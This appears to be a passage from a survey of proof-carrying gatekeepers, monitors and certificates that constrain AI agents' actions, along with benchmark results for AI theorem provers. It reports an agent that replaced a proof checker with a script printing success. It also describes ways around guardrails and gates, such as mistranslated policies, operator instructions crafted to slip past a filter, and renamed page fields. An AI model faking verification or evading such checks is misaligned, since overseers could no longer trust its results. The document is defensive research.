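The theorem concerns a mathematical monitor, and engineers must still make the real monitor intercept every effect and describe each one correctly. A monitor in the operating system's kernel, for example, can detect where an encrypted web request is going but not whether it is a GET request. The formal description also omits the part of a web address after the domain name, so on a badly designed site, this monitor couldn't distinguish a GET request that deletes data from one that reads a page. David and colleagues explicitly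 exclude from their guarantee the content of permitted messages and any information hidden in the messages' timing.

### Formal derivations

A program can check a formal derivation one step at a time. If the checker is sound and accepts the derivation, the obligation follows from the definitions and assumptions, though it may not express what people wanted.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes using derivations to make trading agents obey financial regulations. Compliance officers write their policies in English, such as a ban on trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Harmonic's theorem-proving AI, Aristotle, translates the policies into Lean. When an agent asks to buy 50,000 Apple shares, an intermediary program combines the request with current figures, such as the firm's capital, into a statement that the trade complies. The trade goes ahead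 only if Lean can prove the statement. At 200 dollars a share, the purchase would cost 10 million dollars, so Lean could prove compliance for a firm with 120 million dollars of available capital but not for one with 80 million.

In this design, the gatekeeper rather than the agent has to find the proof, using Lean's automated tools. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks it. Rashie and Rashi label a failed attempt "refuted", although Lean may only have failed to find a proof. The difference hardly matters for simple arithmetic, which the tools can prove or disprove. For a more complicated policy, the gatekeeper might fail to find a proof for a compliant trade that an agent with more time could have justified.

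The obligation also has to allow for price changes, because the agent requests a market order, which the exchange fills at whatever price is available. Either the statement would have to cover the highest price the order could reach, or the order would need a price cap.

A more general weakness is the translation from English. The 10% rule could apply to each trade or to the day's trades combined. Both versions compile in Lean, so a successful compile doesn't show which one the compliance officer meant. Rashie and Rashi call the translation step the system's main vulnerability, because an attacker who gets the translator to represent a forbidden action as a permitted one can then obtain valid proofs. The suggested remedies include a fixed table linking business terms to Lean symbols, and a trial period in which the firm compares Lean's results with human reviewers' decisions. These precautions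 are sensible, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that firms would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

Rashie and Rashi also claim a verification time of about 5 microseconds. This figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, its language for writing access rules. In an article about Cedar, the developers of Lean give the same 5 microseconds per test case for the Lean program, compared with 7 for the Rust version. Those tests run the finished Lean program on an access request and compare its answer with the Rust program's. They don't measure how long it takes to find or check a proof about a new action. Rashie and Rashi report no experiment on trades, so the speed and accuracy of their proposed system remain unknown.

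### Barrier functions for physical systems

For a physical system such as a furnace or a water tank, the certificate can be a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Control engineers call it a *barrier function* or barrier certificate. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x and must meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in which the system may start.
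2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that the model allows one step later.

The system starts where B is at most zero, and no step takes it out of that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This is the same induction Necula used for loops in proof-carrying code.

Suppose an agent controls the water level x in a tank. The level must stay between 6 and 10 metres, and it starts between 7.5 and 8.5. Each minute the agent's pumps change the level by u, while rain and demand change it by an unpredictable amount w between −0.5 and 0.5, so

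x′ = x + u + w.

The agent asks to run the pumps by the rule u = (8 − x)/2, which moves the level halfway back to 8 metres every minute. It attaches the certificate

B(x) = |x − 8| − 1.

This function is at most zero exactly when the level is between 7 and 9 metres. All the starting levels are in that range and all the unsafe ones are outside it, so the first two conditions hold. For the third, the checker substitutes the agent's rule into the model and gets x′ = 4 + x/2 + w. The new level increases with both x and w, so its lowest possible value is 4 + 3.5 − 0.5 = 7 and its highest is 4 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 9. Both are within the range, so the third condition also holds and the checker accepts.

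If the agent had attached |x − 8| − 0.5 instead, the checker would have rejected it, because a level of 8.5 can rise to 8.75 in one minute. The pump rule would be just as safe, and the agent would only need to find a better certificate.

Acceptance says nothing about disturbances outside the model. If rain actually raised the level by 1.1 metres every minute, the level would approach 10.2 metres and the tank would overflow, despite a valid certificate. The checker also relies on the gauge that measures the level. And this model describes the level only once a minute, so someone has to rule out dangerous peaks in between. A continuous-time model avoids that problem by replacing the third condition with a limit on how fast B can change:

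dB/dt ≤ −αB(x), for some constant α > 0.

B can then rise while it is negative, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It cannot cross zero, because B at time t is at most its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt).

Engineers can also fix a barrier function in advance and use it as a rule. At a level of 8.4 metres, the gatekeeper could admit any pump setting that changes the level by between −0.9 and 0.1, since the next level would then be between 7 and 9 whatever the weather. The agent wouldn't need to attach a certificate. A certificate becomes useful when the agent proposes a control rule that the engineers haven't analysed.

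Checking the third condition can also be hard when there are many variables. If the model uses polynomials, the agent can help by rewriting an expression as a sum of squares. For example, the identity x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1 shows that the left side is always positive, and the checker only has to multiply out the right side to verify the identity. The programs that search for such identities usually produce approximate numbers, so the checker needs exact arithmetic or strict bounds on rounding errors. Otherwise, it might accept a false inequality.

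### Sensor evidence

A barrier function is of little use if the gatekeeper doesn't know the system's state. Self-driving cars interpret camera and laser data with large neural networks, which nobody knows how to verify. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) considers giving the car's safety monitor its own, simpler perception system, but concludes that this wouldn't work.

They give snow as an example of the difficulty. A LiDAR sensor measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect pulses too. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the readings are close, it can miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snow on an empty road. Adding an algorithm that distinguishes snow from obstacles would make the monitor too complex to verify.

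Jackson and colleagues leave the interpretation of sensor readings to the car's main controller, which nobody has to trust. The controller sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, such as continuing at the current speed, and a selection of readings signed by the sensor. The certificate may also include an interpretation, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Each reading from far ahead is physical evidence that the sensor's pulse had a clear path. The monitor checks the signatures and confirms that the readings reach far enough and cover the car's path densely enough.

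The controller can leave out the reflections from snow and use pulses that passed between the flakes. It can't hide a motorcycle this way, because every pulse aimed at the motorcycle bounces back early. The controller can't make up readings, so it would have no distant ones from that part of the path, and the certificate would have a gap there.

An accepted certificate rules out only obstacles above a certain size. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 17 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres, and something narrower could stand between them. The required distance also depends on the car's speed and braking. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, before allowing for any delay.

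The large neural networks are no longer in the trusted computing base, which is a big improvement, but the sensors, the brakes and the low-level control software still are. If a LiDAR pulse passes through a glass barrier, the reading is genuine and correctly signed but misleading. The signature also has to cover the time of the reading, or the controller could reuse one from when the road was empty. Jackson and colleagues tried the design on a race car and formally verified the LiDAR check. They also designed certificates for staying in a lane but had not yet formally verified them.

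### Succinct and zero-knowledge proofs

Sometimes the calculation behind a claim is too long for the checker to repeat. A *succinct cryptographic proof* is a short piece of data that lets the checker verify that the calculation came out as claimed. Sometimes the checker isn't allowed to see the evidence, for example because it consists of medical records. A *zero-knowledge* proof lets the checker verify the result without revealing anything else about the private data used in the calculation.

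Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching such proofs to agents' actions. The main step is to translate a policy into algebra, with zero standing for true and any positive number for false:

| Logical statement | Algebraic expression |
|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |

Suppose a payment must go to account 17 or account 23 and must be for exactly 50 EUR. For account r and amount a, the policy becomes

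(r − 17)² × (r − 23)² + (a − 50)².

A payment of 50 EUR to account 23 complies because it gives 0, while the same payment to account 20 gives 9 × 9 = 81 and doesn't comply. Inequalities need a separate test that returns 0 or 1.

The certificate names the policy and the action and contains the public data, the key and settings for verification, and the cryptographic proof itself. That proof is for the statement

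there is some private data w for which R(public data, w) = 0,

where R is the algebraic form of the policy for this action. The gatekeeper checks the proof with a key it has approved in advance and refuses the action if the check fails.

Checking can be quick because a few random tests will almost certainly reveal an error in a polynomial identity. Two different polynomials of degree at most one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the checker picks a point at random from 2^128 possibilities, the chance that it misses a difference is less than 1 in 10^32. Real proof systems add cryptography that stops the prover from changing its polynomials after it learns the point. Accepting such a proof therefore depends on cryptographic assumptions and carries a tiny probability of error, unlike accepting a formal derivation.

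Gabbay uses powers of numbers to illustrate the difference between a true claim and a certified one. To certify that 2² = 4, the prover supplies a table whose entries point to the entries they depend on. The entry for 2² points to the one for 2¹, which points to the one for 2⁰. A table that contains only "2² = 4" fails, even though the equation is true, because that entry points to one that is missing.

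The words "there is some private data" in the statement can also let an agent use forged data. A hospital's agent, for example, might have to show that a patient consented to the release of a file. If the policy requires only that a suitable consent form exists, the agent could invent one and prove that it meets every condition, and the zero-knowledge property would hide the forgery. The policy must also require something that ties the form to the real patient, such as the patient's digital signature.

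People must still trust the policy, the program that translates it into algebra, and whoever approves the keys and settings. Gabbay gives no timings for the proposal and leaves measuring the overhead of proving to future work. Producing a succinct proof usually takes much more computation than the original calculation, so the method is most attractive when privacy matters or when many parties need to check the same result.

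### Audit records that people call proofs

The certificates in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) are audit records, although the title suggests a system like the travel contract's. The paper addresses the difficulty of reviewing agents that companies run on many platforms. Publishing a file might be a typed command on one platform and a tool call on another, but a reviewer wants the same information about both. Wang's record contains a standard description of the action, notes from the software that ran it, any human approvals, material that lets a reviewer replay the decision, and digital fingerprints that reveal later changes.

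The system opens the record after an initial decision on whether the action may go ahead. It stores the agent's assumptions, waits for a person's approval if necessary, and adds the outcome. For a published file, the record might show that the agent used an employee's personal account and that the destination was public. It also shows whether the approval process could have stopped the action or was notified only afterwards.

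Wang uses the word "proof" even for the record of an action that never ran, calling it a "non-execution proof". That is reasonable for an audit, since a blocked attempt to publish a file should be recorded too. But the record documents a decision made by the system's policies and does not derive the action's safety from a model of its effects.

One of Wang's experiments shows that a system can make correct decisions without keeping an intact record. The test replayed each of 24 scenarios on four kinds of platform, for a total of 96 cases. The full system chose the expected response in all of them, compared with 58.3% for a simple set of fixed rules. When Wang removed the component that protects records from tampering, the system still chose the expected response every time, but the share of cases with a complete proof fell to 70.8%. The perfect score is weak evidence, because the scenarios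 are private and Wang says that the system's categories closely match those the test was designed to exercise.

### Attestations

People who talk to an agent run by someone else usually have to take the operator's word that it uses a safety filter, or guardrail. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses *remote attestation* to check this claim. In remote attestation, a hardware platform signs a statement about which program is running on it.

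The operator runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a protected part of a computer. The platform calculates a fingerprint of the program that contains the guardrail, the program calculates another from the user's message and the agent's response, and the platform signs both. The user calculates the expected fingerprints from the published code and the conversation and compares them with the signed ones. The operator does not have to reveal the agent's instructions.

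Jin and colleagues tested the method by changing the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and the user's check detected every change. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5. Running inside the protected area made the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower and required a machine that cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. The added delay and expense seem manageable for a chatbot.

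However, acceptance shows only that the guardrail ran. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, so an unsafe response can easily come with a valid attestation. A dishonest operator can also study the public guardrail and write instructions that get harmful responses past it. If the operator's agent can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their method as proof of safety.

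Attestation is more valuable when the attested program enforces a strong guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues use it to let the family and the travel agency confirm which gatekeeper software is running before they sign the contract. The attestation then shows that the gatekeeper will demand a proof for every action, and each proof shows that an action respects the contract. However, attestation does not rule out bugs in the gatekeeper itself.

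### Certifying a sequence of steps

Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi argue in *No Certificate, No Execution* (2026) that a certificate should cover a whole *trace*, meaning the planned sequence of steps together with its data sources, calculations and approvals. The agent submits the trace before it acts. A separate certifier then issues a certificate, rejects the trace, or passes it to a person or a stronger certifier.

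Their main example is a policy that allows at most five queries to a protected database in a given period. An agent could break the policy by making six queries, each acceptable on its own. This is a good argument against judging every action in isolation, but a gatekeeper that keeps a record of past actions can enforce the limit. The budget clause of David and colleagues tracks how much of the budget every admitted action has used, so it would reject the sixth query without seeing the plan.

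Certifying a trace has a clearer advantage when a policy requires something to happen later. Suppose an agent may retrieve personal data only if it deletes the data afterwards. A gatekeeper that can only block actions can't make the agent delete the data, and David and colleagues exclude such requirements from their theorem. A certifier can reject any plan that omits the deletion, but the system still needs a way to delete the data if the agent stops partway through the plan.

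A trace can also justify a conclusion. An agent may correctly report that a company's profit margin improved even though it compared one quarter with a full year or confused thousands with millions. Liu Yanglet and colleagues would require evidence that the agent used an authorised source, matched the periods and units, and did a calculation that the certifier can repeat.

Their certificate is a stack of up to nine parts, which cover such things as the agent's identity and credentials, risk limits, privacy and human approval. A risk limit might come with a formal derivation, while the evidence of human approval might be a signed record. Some parts could be zero-knowledge proofs, which might show, for example, that the agent stayed within its query budget without revealing the queries. Actions with higher stakes need more evidence. An action with no external effect needs only a log entry,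 but one that could harm a whole financial system needs an outside review.

Under the safety theorem, every completed run is permissible if three assumptions hold: the certifier approves only permissible traces, the system runs only approved traces, and each run conforms to its approved trace. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the difficulty is in satisfying them. Conformance is especially hard to ensure because tools often return unexpected results. If the recipient's bank details change after a person approves a payment, the old approval must not cover the new payment. Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest tying each approval to a fingerprint of the trace and a time limit. An agent would then need a new certificate to change its plan.

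They also give a formula for how much an agent can get done under such a system. If g is the share of its proposed traces that are impermissible, m the share that are permissible but fail to get a certificate, and u the share that are impermissible but get one anyway, then the share that can run is

1 − g − m + u.

With a sound certifier, u is zero, so an agent with g = 20% and m = 15% could run 65% of its plans. Liu Yanglet and colleagues have proposed a framework but haven't built a complete system, so nobody yet knows what values of m are realistic.

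### Comparison of the forms

| Form | What comes with the request | What the checker computes | What acceptance implies | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules the gatekeeper decides alone | Nothing | Whether the request and the recorded history satisfy the rules | The request obeys the rules | The rules, the recorded facts and the interception of every action |
| Formal derivation | A proof, unless the gatekeeper finds its own | Whether each step is valid | The obligation follows from the definitions and assumptions | The definitions, the tool models and the proof checker |
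| Barrier function | A function, sometimes with algebraic identities | Whether the function meets the three conditions | The modelled system never reaches an unsafe state | The model, the limits on disturbances and the measurements |
| Sensor evidence | Selected readings with the sensor's signature | Signatures, distances and coverage | The path was clear of obstacles above a certain size | The sensors, the brakes and the required stopping distance |
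| Succinct cryptographic proof | A short proof and some public data | Whether the proof passes a cryptographic test | Suitable private data exist, except with a tiny probability of error | The policy, its translation into algebra and the cryptography |
| Audit record | A description, approvals and notes from the platform | Whether the record is complete and unchanged, and whether the decision replays | The record is consistent | Whoever supplied the entries, and the policy behind the decision |
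| Attestation | Fingerprints signed by a hardware platform | Whether the signature and fingerprints match | The named program ran | The hardware platform and the quality of the program |
| Certified trace | A plan with evidence for each requirement | Whether the evidence is sufficient, and later whether the run conforms | The plan satisfies the policy | The policy, the certifier, the stored history and the check on conformance |

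## Finding the proofs, and what gating costs

A gatekeeper that demands a formal proof for every action is useful only if the agent can find proofs quickly enough and without too much computation. Nobody has to trust the search software, so the agent's owner can use anything that works, such as the agent's own language model, a separate AI prover, or Lean's automated tactics, which are small programs that try standard proof steps.

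### Drafting, rejection and repair

Ciliberto and colleagues compare the agent's work to ordinary programming. The agent writes a call and its proof much as a programmer writes code and tests, and the gatekeeper responds like a compiler. It either performs the call or returns an error message. After an error, the agent repairs the proof or changes its plan.

Which of these makes sense depends on why the proof failed. If the fee pushes the 1,050 EUR room over the family's budget, more work on the proof is pointless and the agent should look for a cheaper room. On another call, the obligation may be true and the proof may only lack a step. The checker rejects the proof in both cases, so the agent has to find out which case it is in.

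It can do so by also trying to prove the opposite. If that succeeds, the agent can drop the call at once. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, built CoCo-Prover, which does something similar. After a failed attempt, one of its components searches for a counterexample by trying concrete values. It also evaluates whether to continue or to return to an earlier point in the proof and try another route.

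Error messages help a great deal. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 fifty programming problems whose known proofs are especially long. Verus, a verifier for Rust, accepted 18 of the model's programs on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The known proofs had been public for months, so the model may have remembered some of them, but that would have helped the first attempt too. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent called Aria. Aria proved 73% to 79% of the lemmas in three large verification projects on the first attempt and needed less than one retry per lemma on average, although the worst case took 28.

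An agent at a gate can't retry forever, because its proof refers to what the agent saw at a particular moment. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the request states how many of the gatekeeper's own control steps may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every state those steps could lead to. If a room's price can rise by 10 EUR per step, a proof that stays valid for five steps must allow for a price up to 50 EUR higher. A longer allowance gives the prover more time but can make the required statement harder to prove, or even false.

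### Routine and hard obligations

Most obligations in the travel contract are routine. The budget rule requires arithmetic on known numbers, and the passport rule requires checking whether a recipient is on a one-entry list. In the example session, the agent proves such statements with one-line scripts that make Lean split the statement into its possible cases and evaluate each one.

An obligation is hard to prove when the proof needs a fact that nobody has written down. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from etcd Raft, a protocol by which a group of servers elects a leader. The goal is to prove that two servers never lead in the same term (a numbered round of the protocol). Suppose one server were leading without having received any votes. This state satisfies the condition, but a second server could then collect a majority and become leader in the same term.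 The protocol never reaches such a state, and the proof has to show why.

The accepted proof uses the stronger invariant that every leader has votes from a majority of servers and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share at least one server. That server voted for only one candidate in the term, so each term has at most one leader.

A contract for an agent can have the same weakness. The obligation covers every compliant state that matches what the agent sees, including states that could never occur. If the constraint is too weak to exclude them, the obligation may be false even though the action is safe. The agent isn't allowed to strengthen the constraint, so the people who write the contract must add the missing facts or show the agent more of the state.

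No procedure can decide every obligation. Suppose a tool runs programs that the agent writes, and the contract forbids them to write to a certain folder. The obligation is then that the program never writes there, however long it runs. If the agent takes any program that leaves the folder alone and adds a last line that writes to it, the new program meets the obligation exactly when the original runs forever. A procedure that decided all such obligations would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The agent can still prove many programs safe, such as one with no write instructions. But if a long search finds no proof, the obligation may be either true or false.

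Longer statements also tend to need much longer proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of large verification projects, including seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The study suggested that, before recent AI, proof size grew with the square of statement size. By that rule, a statement ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long, which is a reason to certify one call at a time.

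Reusing lemmas also saves work. When Yao and colleagues removed the component of CoCo-Prover that proposes shared lemmas, the cost of attempting 30 test problems rose by 42% and the prover solved 27 instead of all 30. Removing the automated tactics raised the cost by 6% and left one problem unsolved. In a gated system, the supplier of a payment tool could prove its maximum charge once, and agents could reuse that lemma for every payment.

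### What AI provers can do in late 2026

The closest evidence on success rates comes from proofs about software, where a benchmark fixes the statement and the AI has to prove it. The easiest benchmarks concern small programs. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work at the verification company Asymptotic, tested their system, Rust-Prover, on the competition problems in VeriContest. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a public proving service that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The benchmarks they used included VERINA, a set of single functions, and NTP4VC, a set of conditions that software generates from programs.

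Other researchers have made harder tests. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a prover developed at Amazon Web Services. EasyProver solved almost everything in the existing benchmarks, so the team created AEGIS, a benchmark of statements about Rust programs translated mechanically into Lean. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses whole software repositories and counts one as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it. The statements to be proved in TLAPS-Bench are properties of real system designs, such as database logs and consensus protocols.

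| Benchmark | Prover and model | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest | Rust-Prover with Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,325 of 1,325 theorems |
| VERINA | Eureka with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 188 of 189 tasks |
| NTP4VC | Eureka with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 585 of 600 conditions |
| AEGIS, 30 minutes per statement | EasyProver with Claude Fable 5 | 1,054 of 2,000 statements |
| Vero, with the code supplied | CoCo-Prover with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26 of 43 repositories |
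| Vero, with the agent also writing the code | Best coding agent tested | 27 of 43 repositories |
| TLAPS-Bench | Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 of 70 targets |

Proofs about small programs are now almost routine. Eureka proved all but one of the VERINA tasks and refuted that one, which lacked a necessary assumption. It also refuted nine of the fifteen NTP4VC conditions it couldn't prove. On AEGIS, EasyProver's success rate ranged from 84% for statements about edge cases to 31% for explicit contracts. An AI agent wrote these statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

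Larger systems are harder to verify because their parts depend on one another. Ye and colleagues found ten Vero repositories that no agent they tested solved. The agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of building a library of lemmas. CoCo-Prover, which keeps track of shared lemmas, solved up to 26 repositories, while ordinary coding agents with the same models solved at most 3. In TLAPS-Bench, the agents also had to discover the invariants. One agent instead replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a success message, so Cheng and colleagues grade each proof in a fresh environment that the agent can't alter.

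Delay matters more at a gate than on a benchmark. Rust-Prover's proofs took 4.3 minutes and cost $1.35 on average, and the slowest took 70 minutes. If a task needed thirty calls with obligations this difficult, the proofs would take about two hours and cost about $40. Cheaper models can write some of these proofs. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems in a sample for about 40 cents each.

Eureka was much cheaper but slower. Its median successful run on NTP4VC took 26 minutes and cost less than 5 cents. It proved only 54% of the conditions within 30 minutes, so its high success rate depended on having no deadline. The model's computation took 86% of the running time and Lean took 9%, so a faster model would save far more time than a faster checker.

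Even a high success rate can leave an agent stuck. If each of twenty necessary calls has a 97.5% chance of getting a proof, independently of the others, all twenty succeed only about 60% of the time. The agent will finish more often than this if it has alternatives, such as another hotel. The travel contract's one-line proofs are also much easier than most of these benchmark problems, so its delays would probably be short. For an agent that has to prove things about software it writes, success rates and delays should be closer to the benchmark results.

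### Testing a gate on agents that read screens

In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested a gate with a simpler kind of certificate. They studied agents that act on screenshots, documents and web pages and may misread them. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that a payment page belongs to the user's electricity company. That belief alone is enough to make the payment seem appropriate, even without a malicious instruction.

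Their gate attaches a short list of conditions, or *predicates*, to each kind of action. Before the agent clicks a button, for example, the button must exist at the click position and match the task, and the content must come from a safe source. Separate programs inspect the page's code, the text in the screenshot and the accessibility tree (a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers), then issue certificates for the predicates they can confirm. The agent can't issue certificates itself. If a certificate is missing or contradicts the action, the gate blocks the action or asks the user.

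These certificates are not proofs. A checker can verify a proof from an untrusted source, but it can't use an agent's description to verify what is on the screen. The programs that inspect the page are therefore part of the trusted computing base.

Zhang and colleagues tested the complete system on 200 tasks they had constructed, 140 involving an unsafe action and 60 harmless. The system executed none of the unsafe actions and completed all the harmless tasks. In a second test with a live browser, it executed none of 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five to the user because it couldn't verify the websites' addresses.

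The abstract says that zero unsafe executions on 200 tasks gives a 95% upper bound of 2.67%. With no failures in n trials, the method they use, the Wilson interval, gives an upper bound of

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

The bound is 1.9% for n = 200 and 2.67% for n = 140. The published bound is therefore correct for the 140 unsafe tasks, which are the relevant ones. The browser test gives a weaker bound of 4.3%. By the same method, its result for harmless actions is compatible with a true acceptance rate from 71% to 94%.

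These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the tests. When the gate used only one source of evidence, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs succeeded. In another test, attackers who could rename or remove the fields that the inspection program reads got past it in 428 of 600 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also report no unsafe executions in 7,488 recorded tasks, but they assumed that every certificate was correct, so that result tests only the gate's logic.

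Inspection and decision together took the gate less than 200 milliseconds per task. The gate also did much better than a language model acting as a safety judge. GPT-5.4 allowed 99% of the unsafe actions when asked only whether each one was safe. The strictest of four improved versions still allowed 79%, and it approved only 71% of the harmless actions.

Other deterministic defences enforce rules on tool calls without checking proofs. CaMeL tracks where values come from and what the agent may do with them, while Progent limits the agent's privileges. According to Zhang and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that 2.23% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against it. In the test that Zhang and colleagues label "Progent", 7 of 30 specially designed attacks succeeded, but the test used a GPT-5.4 judge that imitates Progent's approach, so the result is only weak evidence about Progent itself.

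A low attack success rate doesn't show how much useful work an agent can still do. FORGE, for example, stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, but agents completed fewer tasks.

### Which results to report together

A gatekeeper that refused every request in Zhang and colleagues' 200 tasks would also execute none of the 140 unsafe actions and get the same 2.67% bound, but it would complete none of the 60 harmless tasks. An evaluation therefore needs to report completed tasks and refused safe calls alongside unsafe executions. It should give the number of cases behind each figure and measure task completion with and without attacks. Delay and cost matter too, because people may bypass a gate that takes too long.

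It would also help to record why a gate that requires proofs refused each safe call, because a single refusal rate would combine causes that need different fixes. If the tool model overstates a fee, a more accurate model would let the gate admit more calls. If the obligation is true but the agent can't prove it, the agent needs a better prover or more lemmas. If the proof arrives too late, the agent needs a faster prover or more time.

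Ciliberto and colleagues report no benchmark results for proof-carrying contracts. They have proved that the design enforces a contract under stated assumptions, but they haven't measured how often an agent working under one finishes its task. They call for an evaluation that measures:

- whether contracts capture what people want, using deliberately chosen outcomes that satisfy the formal terms but defeat the purpose
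- how long agents take to find proofs and the gatekeeper takes to check them, how often agents can reuse lemmas, and how many requests expire before approval
- how many tasks agents complete, alongside violations and rejected calls
- the total cost, including writing the contract, running the gatekeeper's control routines and paying for outside services

They want researchers to compare these results with other safeguards on the same tasks.

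## How the gatekeeper runs or refuses an action

Once the agent has found a proof, the gatekeeper has to run the right call, run it only once, and start it before the proof goes out of date. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, a twelve-line loop does this. It alternates between the agent's calls and *control steps*, which are fallback routines that the gatekeeper runs without input from the agent.

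### One cycle of the loop

Suppose the travel agent wants to book the Hotel Aurora for 900 EUR.

1. The gatekeeper publishes a numbered view of the current state, say view 10. The number counts the control steps since the contract started.
2. The agent sends a request that names the tool, the input, the view it used and the number of control steps the proof allows for, say six. It attaches the proof.
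3. The gatekeeper confirms that the contract permits this tool and input, looks up its own copy of view 10, and builds the obligation.
4. A separate process checks the proof. Meanwhile the control steps continue, and views 11, 12 and so on appear.
5. If the checker accepts the proof and no more than six control steps have passed since view 10, the gatekeeper runs the call and waits for it to return. It then deletes the acceptance.
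6. The gatekeeper reads the state again, adds the reading to a log that both parties can inspect, and runs a control step. The next cycle begins.

If the proof fails or no request is ready, the cycle consists only of a control step.

Some monitors can also hold an action before deciding whether to run or refuse it. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor for agents in isolated environments, does this by, for example, keeping changed files in a staging area until it reaches a decision. A monitor often has incomplete information about where an instruction came from, so an immediate decision will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. The agent may keep working while an action is held, so the monitor must tell it about any later refusal. A proof-carrying design avoids these late refusals by making the agent justify the action before it runs.

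### No other route to the tools

The loop is useless if the agent can also reach the payment service directly. Security engineers use the term *complete mediation* for the requirement that every access to a protected object pass through an authorisation check. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

Suppose the agent had the family's card details and made a payment directly during a control step, taking the real spending over 2,000 EUR. The gatekeeper's records would show a breach if they changed to include the payment, and would otherwise wrongly show that spending was within the budget. Either the model of the control step was wrong because it left out this possibility, or the model included it and nobody could have proved that the control step keeps spending within the budget.

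Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent in a sandbox with no network connection, except perhaps to the company that hosts its language model, and keep passwords and records out of its reach. They restrict access this way because adding direct payments to every tool model would give every call a possible outcome that breaks the budget, so the agent could never prove an obligation. The agent also can't influence a call that is already running, because each tool receives only the input fixed at the start.

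Under these conditions, anything that can happen during a call could also happen if someone switched the agent off once the call had started. Engineers can therefore model each tool once and use that model for every agent. An agent may keep any direct access whose possible effects are all harmless and covered by the models, but full isolation is usually easier to justify.

Whether mediation is complete depends on where engineers put the gate. A monitor that handles only declared tool calls can miss what a tool does while running. *Kairos* monitors all input and output of the isolated environment, which has no other channel to the outside. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system's kernel, before the kernel carries them out. It can block one harmful operation inside a tool run and let the rest proceed. However, a language model decides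 the cases that its preset rules don't cover, so its decisions come without proofs even though the mediation is strict.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) treats complete mediation as an engineering task, since a theorem about a gate can only assume it. The simplest of its methods puts the gate at the one point where an agent framework invokes tools. A second scans the code for calls that bypass the gate, but it can miss calls the program selects at runtime and calls inside third-party code. The strongest uses kernel or network settings to let tool processes reach only the gate. This takes more work to integrate, but it doesn't rely on programmers remembering to route calls through the gate.

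### Running the checked call, and only once

The gatekeeper must run exactly the call it checked. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested agent frameworks for a similar requirement, that a person's approval applies only to the exact action they approved. Of the eight frameworks it could measure, three passed, one passed partially and four failed. Pydantic AI, for example, took the arguments of an approved call from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, custom code could change the arguments after an earlier piece of custom code had approved them.

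The gatekeeper avoids this by passing the tool the same values it used to build the obligation. When the input is itself a program, the compiler and the computer that runs the program must also behave as defined in the proof.

An accepted request must also not run twice. With 900 EUR of a 2,000 EUR budget already committed, an agent can prove that a 600 EUR booking fits, but running it twice would bring the total to 2,100 EUR. Two different bookings could also exceed the budget if the agent proved both from the same view, since each fits alone. The loop therefore also rejects a request if another of the agent's calls has run since the view that the request cites.

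Ensuring that an approval works only once is harder when a system can return to an earlier saved state. In five of the cases in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an approval worked only once within a run, but the approved action executed again after someone restored the run and resumed it. These approvals had no unique number or expiry date of their own. A gatekeeper that restarted from an old backup could make the same mistake, so its record of used requests has to survive a restart.

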